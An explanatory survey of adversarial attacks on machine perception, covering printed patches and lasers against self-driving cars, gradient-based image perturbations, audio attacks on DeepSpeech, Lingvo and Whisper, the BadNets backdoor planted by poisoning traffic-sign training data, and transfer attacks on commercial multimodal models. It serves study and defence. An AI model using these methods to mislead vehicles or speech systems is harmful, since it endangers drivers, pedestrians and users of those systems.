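# Attacks on machine perception through stickers, lasers and altered images or sound

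## How a perception system works and where an attacker can reach it

Attacks on machine perception are attempts to make a computer system misinterpret what its sensors record. The targets include driver-assistance and self-driving software, surveillance cameras and voice assistants. In each, a sensor passes its readings to a trained model, a program that learned from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The sensors, signal processing and trained models form the perception system, which describes what is in the surroundings, where it is and how it moves. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on a road sign, shine a laser at a camera, play a sound that a voice assistant transcribes as a command, or alter a stored photograph.

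Research on these attacks is one branch of adversarial machine learning, which also covers spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) puts the wider literature at more than 11,000 papers published between 2021 and July 2024. The literature on vehicles is far smaller. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, started from 124 candidate papers and kept 48 peer-reviewed ones from 2019 to 2025.

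### From a stop sign to the brakes

A car that stops by itself at a stop sign has to turn reflected light into pressure on the brakes. The sign's red paint absorbs most of the green and blue in daylight, and part of the light it reflects enters a camera behind the windscreen. The lens focuses this light on the image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that lands on it, and the chip converts the charge into a number. An image processor then builds a picture from these numbers. Each cell typically sits behind a filter that passes only part of the spectrum, so the processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring cells. It also corrects the brightness and smooths out noise. The result is one frame, and the camera produces perhaps 20 of them a second.

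The frame goes to a detector, a neural network that outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. Software drops the boxes that score below a set threshold. The experiments repeatedly use two families of detector. YOLO finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then labels them.

A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so a sign missed in one frame is not lost immediately. The planner combines the tracked objects with the car's position and a map to choose a path and a speed, in this case zero at the line. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an architecture whose last step converts the planned path into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. Khan and colleagues point out that every module in such a chain treats the output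 of the one before it as correct. An error at the camera can therefore affect braking, but the tracker may bridge a few bad frames, or the map may already contain the sign.

A spoken command takes a similar route. A microphone turns sound waves into a varying voltage, a converter samples the voltage thousands of times a second, and a speech model turns the samples into words. Other software then matches the words to an action, such as placing a call or unlocking a door, and carries it out.

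### Points of entry

The object being sensed is the simplest thing for an attacker to change. Putting a sticker or poster on a sign requires no access to any car, and it stays in place for every car that passes. Researchers use the term "adversarial patch" for a printed pattern that changes a model's output when it is in view. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for a printed patch and medium for a calibrated laser aimed at a vehicle's laser range-finder.

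An attacker can also leave the object alone and change the light or sound on its way to the sensor, for example by projecting an image onto a blank surface or playing a recording in the room. Other attacks target the sensor directly. Sensor spoofing sends a false signal that the sensor records as real, while dazzling floods the sensor with light so that it records little or nothing useful. Some attacks exploit a side effect of the hardware. Khan and colleagues list studies that used sound to blur a camera's image and others that used electromagnetic interference to distort range measurements.

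Once the sensor has captured a scene, the scene exists only as data. Someone who can reach the stored file or the connection between sensor and computer can set every pixel or sound sample exactly. In a moving car, that usually requires having already broken into the vehicle's electronics, and an attacker with that much access may have easier attacks available than changing pixels. Where people submit their own files, as when a user uploads a photograph to a service that screens images, they already have the access they need. An attacker can also tamper with the examples the model learns from, long before the system is in use.

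In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues examined, the attack manipulates what goes into the sensor, while in the other seven it acts on the processing behind it.

### What the sensors measure

A camera measures only how much light of each colour reaches each cell of its sensor during the exposure, so a steel stop sign, a poster of one and a picture of one on a screen produce the same readings if they send the same light through the lens. Light from a projector or laser adds to the light from the scene. Many cameras record the image row by row (a rolling shutter), so a fast-flickering lamp can leave stripes across a frame.

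A microphone measures how air pressure varies at one point. A voice in the room and a good loudspeaker playing that voice produce nearly the same waveform, and anything else that moves the microphone's membrane or disturbs its circuit also registers as sound. Any check on the source of the sound has to happen afterwards, in software that compares voices or the sound's arrival times at several microphones.

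LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. The distance to an object is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between pulse and echo, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to produce a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. In the basic design, nothing in an echo identifies the laser that produced it, so an attacker can add false points to the cloud by shining another laser at the sensor when an echo could arrive. Some newer models vary their pulses to make false points harder to create.

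None of these sensors can authenticate the signals they receive. A bank can sign a message cryptographically, and the recipient's software can verify the signature. Daylight reflected from a road sign carries no such signature, so a perception system can only check whether a signal is plausible.

### How attacks differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. If *x* is the original input and *f*(*x*) is the model's label for it, the attacker looks for a change δ, called the perturbation, such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*) while δ stays within some limit. In experiments on image files, the limit is often a cap on how much any one pixel can change, set low enough that a person doesn't notice. A patch can be obvious to a person but has to fit inside a small area. NIST's definition requires the altered input to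 be similar to the original by some measure of distance, which fits faint perturbations better than patches.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which for NIST includes its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST says these attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Black-box attackers usually design the attack on a model they do have, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target, which is known as transfer. Transfer matters a great deal for cars on sale because their software is closed. According to Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while most attacks on LiDAR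 and radar assume white-box knowledge. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not whether an outsider could find it.

Attacks differ in their aim. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. Other attacks change an object's label, so the system may classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Many vehicles combine data from several sensors into a single representation of their surroundings, a practice called sensor fusion. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before detection, while late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then reconciles the results. Gupta and Passerone note that early fusion can spread a disturbance in one sensor's data into the shared representation, whereas late fusion keeps separate results that are easier to check against each other. Few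 studies have tested the natural assumption that fusion defeats an attack on one sensor. Khan and colleagues found only seven that attacked fused systems.

### Success per frame and success per drive

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it means little unless the reader knows what counts as an attempt. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in under three seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames a second takes about 54 frames in that time. Researchers can count each frame as an attempt, or count the whole drive past the sign as one. They can also ignore the detector's output and record only whether the car stopped.

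In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models on sale in the United States. They displayed an ordinary sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, because their software had stored the detection with its location and cleared it only when the car passed that point. By contrast, ordinary tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

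With such a memory, one correct detection anywhere on the approach defeats a hiding attack, and one false detection is enough for an appearing attack. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an approach divided into two equal stretches, where an attack always works in one stretch and never in the other. The attack succeeds in 50% of frames. A hiding attack with this rate fails on every drive, because the car detects and stores the sign in the stretch where the attack doesn't work, while an appearing attack with the same rate succeeds on every drive.

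They also give a formula for this. If an attack works with probability *x* in each of *m* stretches, a hiding attack succeeds over the whole drive with probability *x*^*m* and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, that gives about 3% and 97%. These are modelled figures that assume the stretches are independent, which they probably are not. A sticker that fails at 20 metres may well fail at 15 for the same reason, and in that case the true gap is narrower, though in the same direction.

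### Two meanings of "poisoning"

NIST divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, alter the input to a model that is already in use. Data poisoning corrupts the examples on which a model is trained. People sometimes use "poisoning" loosely for feeding a sensor false input, such as a doctored sign or a fake echo, but the technical literature does not. Removing a sticker from a sign ends that attack, while a fault from poisoning stays in the model and is present in every car that runs a copy.

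*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of an attack made during training, using traffic signs. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside party, who is the attacker, to train a neural network and then checks the network's accuracy on images kept back for that purpose. The experiment used 8,612 images of US signs and a Faster R-CNN detector that sorts signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square the size of a sticky note onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on them together with the original images.

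The resulting network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The square triggers a planted fault, called a backdoor. On unaltered images the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so the customer, whose test images don't contain the square, would have found almost nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign in that single photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence, but the test did not involve a vehicle.

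The backdoor remained partly effective after retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted a network with a backdoor to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers on clean images. The adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. In a network adapted from one without a backdoor, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 points.

To fool a model without a backdoor, a sticker attacker must search for a pattern that happens to work. With a backdoor, almost any mark can be the trigger, even a sticky note, because the model has been trained to respond to it. However, planting a backdoor requires access. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and Gupta and Passerone likewise judge that poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data or the model. The attacker must then also place the trigger in front of the finished system.

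### What each kind of evidence can answer

Research in this field often tests attacks on photographed signs rather than on cars in traffic. Only 15 of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) similarly criticizes earlier studies of attacks that hide objects from a car's perception for measuring the effect on the detector alone, without the rest of the driving system.

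Researchers use different methods to answer different questions. They use theory to study why a small change to an input can alter a model's output, and whether better training could prevent it. Experiments on image and audio files show whether a particular model fails when the attacker controls every pixel or sample, which nobody can do on a street. Bench tests use a real camera, microphone or LiDAR instead of a file to check whether the device records the false signal. Trials with stickers and printed objects also test the effects of distance, viewing angle and changing light.

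Even a reliable misreading may not affect the journey. Finding out whether it does requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs steer the vehicle and so change what its sensors record next. Tests on products bought from a dealer can show whether an outsider's attack works on unpublished software, though only for the models and versions tested. Reports from ordinary use can help show whether anyone carries out these attacks, but a lack of reports is hard to interpret because a successful attack may look like an ordinary malfunction. Trials of defences also need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, because a defence that stops only the attacks that existed before it may fail against later ones.

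## Theories of why small changes fool a trained model

Theoretical work on adversarial examples usually starts with an image that already exists as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and an attacker who can change every number a little. The attacker's task is to find the change that does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as an optimisation problem:

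maximise *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in *S*

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, δ the perturbation and *S* the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, are written θ. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.01 when *p* is 99% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, whereas the attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts δ to make the loss large. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label *t* minimises *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *t*) instead.

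### Limits on the size of a change

Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with a different one. Researchers usually cap one of three quantities:

- the largest change to any single value, written ‖δ‖∞
- the total change, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- the number of pixels that change at all, however much each one changes

The cap is usually written ε. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, a common per-value cap is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this cap for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74. That is almost the same as the 1.73 produced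 by turning a single pixel from black to white, even though the first change is spread faintly over the whole picture.

### The linear argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had recently reported such examples, and early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

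A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is *w*·*x*. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score to *w*·*x* + *w*·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each of the *n* terms in *w*·δ then adds to the score, and if the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

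An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up and shift the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The aligned changes therefore have almost 400 times the effect, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases. This is why a camera can cope with ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to a pattern no stronger than that noise. Whether a shift of 15 changes the label depends on how far apart the scores were originally, which this calculation does not cover.

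A deep network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss behaves roughly as if it were. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓ*L*, lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises, and it takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the perturbation

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

and named it the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation. On a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that reads all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The limit in both tests was 0.25, a change that people can see but that leaves the digits easy to read. Training the deeper network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped. It still misclassified 86.2% of the altered digits, which fits the arithmetic on random signs.

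*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption behind the method. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. If the linear argument were exact, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The argument explains how many tiny changes can add up, and it leads to an attack that works, but it only roughly describes how the network behaves between the original image and the altered one.

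### Projected gradient descent

Because the gradient changes as the image changes, an attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating after each. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
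4. If a value is now more than ε away from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

One round is *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))), where Π is the projection. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

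This search may not find the worst perturbation, since it could stop at a minor peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Because this is unproven, a model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true accuracy under attack, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. Mądry and colleagues also used the search during training to make networks more resistant.

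### High-dimensional geometry

One group of theories about why adversarial examples are so common depends only on how much of the input space a network gets wrong, not on how the network computes. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a model must tell which of two concentric spheres a data point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1.0 and 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019). Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far a point can be, on average, from the nearest error.

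Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1. These errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. On a three-dimensional sphere, the cap begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, a long way from most points. When the number of dimensions *n* is large, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, and a cap containing 1% of it begins at a height of about 2.33/√*n*. For *n* = 150,528 that is 0.006, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. A model that is right 99% of the time therefore has an error very close to a typical point.

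Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) for classes that are spread widely enough over the sphere. Their guarantee weakens as the data become more concentrated, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values, which is the main objection to the geometric theories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

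*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies a related inequality to Gaussian noise, so the argument can start from one real photograph. Suppose we add random noise of standard deviation σ to each value in the photograph, and a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an image the model misclassifies. That distance is small compared with the noise itself, which moves each copy about 388σ from the original in an image with 150,528 values. This result ties adversarial examples to ordinary mistakes on noisy images, but it doesn't explain why networks make those mistakes.

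Experiments give the geometric view some support. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports evidence that the number of input values affects both whether adversarial examples arise and how well an attacker can make the model output a chosen label. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better, though even the most resistant had sets of about 250 dimensions.

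The measured dimension in that correlation may partly reflect how easily the network is fooled, rather than being a separate cause. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network's confidence was high. If a network needs only a slight alteration, the samples stay close to random noise, which is high-dimensional.

### Real but fragile features

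Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image *x*, such as how furry it looks. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Some features may be useful but not robust, such as a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that improves its accuracy, including ones that people can't see.

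To test this, they picked a wrong label for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They then saved the image with the wrong label, so a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The training set looked entirely mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would have been consistently wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated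 both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a more resistant network. The images had as many pixels as before, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, the gain depended heavily on the size of the attack. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on altered images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 3.7% for a standard network. With a limit of 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 0.7%.

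Some adversarial examples don't use these features. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' combined output. If the output hardly changed, they classed the example as a bug, a flaw peculiar to one trained network. By their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 64.3% of the successful attacks at a perturbation limit of 1/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. They also built examples designed not to affect the copies. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of these returned to the correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

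Another explanation is that networks have seen too few examples and have learned accidental patterns in their training set. The relabelling experiment counts against this, because accidental patterns would not help with new photographs. However, Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out other causes, and a network may still need more examples to learn to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Bugs, which differ between training runs, look more like accidents of training than fragile features do.

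### Overlapping features inside the network

Researchers have recently studied how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are present at once.

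An attacker can use the overlap between features. If three features, A, B and C, are stored as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, any two overlap by −0.5. Lowering B and C by one unit each therefore raises the reading of A by one unit, although nothing relevant to A has changed. With hundreds of overlapping features, many small changes can add up in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how many features were present at a time, and vulnerability generally rose as superposition increased. Training the toy networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, the only measure they had was indirect, but it also suggested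 less superposition in the resistant versions. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts on an artificial task once the network had as many internal dimensions as classes. They then tested whether the overlap between classes predicted how attacks on image classifiers affected the scores of unrelated classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they limited the network's last layer to two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, so the clearest result comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. They conclude that superposition is enough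 to cause adversarial examples, but they don't claim that it is the only cause.

### Why attacks transfer between models

Transfer is a good test of these theories because they make different predictions about it. Goodfellow and colleagues presented linearity as the first explanation of transfer. If separately trained networks end up with similar weights, the same pattern of signs will mislead them all. The geometric theorems imply that every model has errors nearby, but not that two models have them in the same places, so they don't predict transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on different data, which should be rare if the examples came from accidents of the training set.

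The fragile-features theory predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models that learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on relabelled images made with a single original network. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the opposite case, which Nakkiran first reported. When the perturbations were designed not to transfer, training on the relabelled images gave accuracies of only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

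The superposition theory predicts that attacks transfer when two networks arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on their artificial task by changing how strongly the input features were correlated, which affects how a network arranges them. With no correlation, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when features were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when strong correlations throughout forced nearly identical arrangements. This is the clearest confirmation of any of the predictions, though only in a very simple network. The result is also compatible with the fragile-features theory, since under both theories the training data make separately trained networks alike.

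Studies of larger models also find that similarity matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on ordinary networks transfer mainly to closely related designs, while attacks built on networks trained to resist attack transfer more widely. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), success depended on what the surrogate and target detectors had in common, such as their basic network design or training data. Low transfer may therefore reflect an unsuitable surrogate rather than a robust target. Attacks can still transfer to commercial systems whose internals the attacker cannot see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to make images that misled such systems.

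An attacker cannot use these theories to predict whether a particular image will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example would fool an unseen model.

### Stickers and lasers fall outside the size limits

Researchers limit the size of the changes as a substitute for measuring what a person would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their limit on the grounds that a classifier should ignore any change too small for the sensor or file format to record. Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each value to represent similarity as people perceive it, and left better measures to later research.

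A sticker is visible, and its colours can differ from the sign's as much as ink allows. Suppose a patch covers 5% of the 224 × 224 image, or about 7,500 values, and the surface beneath it is mid-grey, so each value can move by 0.5. With the same weights of 0.01, the patch could shift a linear model's score by about 38, more than twice the effect of the faint perturbation spread over the whole image. This estimate is rough because the linear approximation gets worse as changes grow. Researchers can restrict the optimisation to the area of a patch, but they must also find a pattern that works at different distances and angles and in different light.

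With a laser, the attacker changes the light reaching the sensor before any file exists. The attacker can't choose δ value by value, because the lens, exposure and electronics determine what the sensor records. Extra light doesn't change a camera pixel that has already reached its maximum. A false echo can add a point to a LiDAR's point cloud, so there may be no original value to compare it with. To apply the optimisation formula to such attacks, researchers must replace the size limit with a description of the signals an attacker can produce and how the sensor responds to them, which requires measurements on real hardware.

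## Experiments on image and audio files

Researchers first experimented on files of photographs and handwritten digits, then on recorded speech, and now test commercial models that answer questions about pictures.

### The ostrich and the panda

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give it a chosen label. They minimised *c*·|*r*| + *L*(*x* + *r*, *l*), where *x* is the photograph, *r* the change, *l* the chosen label and *L* the loss. *c* sets how much the size of the change counts, and they searched for a value at which the network only just gave the chosen label.

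"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that a small change caused misclassification for every image tested, on every network. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a randomly selected set of altered pictures "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

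Random noise did far less damage than designed changes. On handwritten digits, a designed change of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also measured how well the changes transfer between networks. They divided 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each half. Changes built for one network made the other misread only 5.9% of the digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker who can't examine the target may therefore have to accept a more visible change.

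The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with the fast gradient sign method. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3%. The method changed each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. Such high confidence was typical. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a larger limit on the changes, a network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A rule that discards low-confidence answers would have missed most of these errors.

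### Choosing what a recogniser transcribes

Speech recognition is harder to attack than a classifier that outputs a single label, because the attacker usually wants a particular sentence, not just a wrong one. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how to get a chosen sentence from DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text.

DeepSpeech takes 16,000 sound samples a second and groups them into 50 frames. For each frame it outputs a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Several sequences can produce the same text. With three frames, five sequences give "hi": hhi, hii, –hi, h–i and hi–. The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all its sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

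The attack starts from any recording *x* and a target phrase *t*, and it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *L*(*x* + δ, *t*)

while keeping the peak loudness of δ below a limit. Each step uses the gradient to adjust all the samples at once. When the search finds a solution, the attacker lowers the limit and continues from there, until no quieter solution turns up.

Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong target transcriptions for each of 100 recordings. Every attempt produced the target text exactly. The added sound peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording, at about 3% of its amplitude. They compare this gap to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. At the loud end of the range, the added sound reached about 18% of the recording's peak.

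The attack could also make DeepSpeech output a sentence when given classical music with no speech in it, using a change that averaged 20 decibels quieter than the music. Making it output nothing when given speech was easiest and needed a change more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

A single step of the fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech misspell a phrase, but could not make it output a phrase the attacker had chosen. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the strong nonlinearity of the network and of the processing before it. The result counts against the linear explanation of adversarial examples, at least for sound.

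### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Listeners could still hear many of these changes as faint noise. Attacks usually limit the largest change to any sample, but this limit is a poor guide to what people hear, because hearing depends on pitch and on what else is playing. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sound that listeners would not notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used it to hide alterations to speech and reported a large improvement in sound quality in listening tests.

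Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied it to Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely from neural networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how much energy each one has at every frequency.
2. Find the loud peaks and work out how far each one raises the threshold of hearing around it.
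3. Search for a small change that produces the target sentence, without regard to masking.
4. Continue the search with a penalty wherever the change rises above the threshold, and drop the limit on its largest value.

The change can then be fairly strong where the speech covers it, and it has to stay faint elsewhere.

All 1,000 attempts made Lingvo output the exact target sentence. By comparison, it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered sentences without an error.

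Qin and colleagues also recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. When they played a single clip and asked about background noise, listeners reported some in 19% of the original clips, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when listeners could compare two clips, they picked the original over the masked version 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who hears a masked clip once, with nothing to compare it to, would probably not notice the change.

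### A short sound that silences Whisper

The attacks described so far need a new calculation for each recording, which can't be done in advance for live speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a single sound that works on almost any speech. They targeted Whisper, OpenAI's widely used family of speech recognisers.

Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it outputs a special end-of-text marker. Raina and colleagues searched for a 0.64-second clip that makes this marker the most probable first output. They ran the search over many recordings at once, with the clip placed before the speech, so that it would work regardless of what the speaker said. The clip probably sounds like a brief burst of static to a person.

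"Muting Whisper" describes short audio clips that, when added to the start of a recording, make a Whisper speech recognition model return an empty transcript. One clip was made for each of eight Whisper models and tested on recordings that had not been used to create it. Depending on the model, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The clips failed mostly on long recordings, and even those transcripts were missing much of their text. On three other collections of speech, including television broadcasts, the clips produced empty transcripts for more than 90% of the recordings with every model.

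The clips worked less well when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing. The clip for the smallest model silenced at least 94% of the recordings in each of four languages, but the clip for the medium model silenced between 10.5% and 50.7%. A clip made for one model is also unlikely to work on another model that was not used in the search. The experiment did not include the largest Whisper model, and the results may not apply to speech systems released since.

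### Commercial models that take images and text

Much of the recent work on image files concerns multimodal models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. The commercial models are closed, so attackers rely on transfer, using images made to fool other models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists an early test from 2023 in which attacks succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard, 26% on Bing, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. Newer versions have replaced all four.

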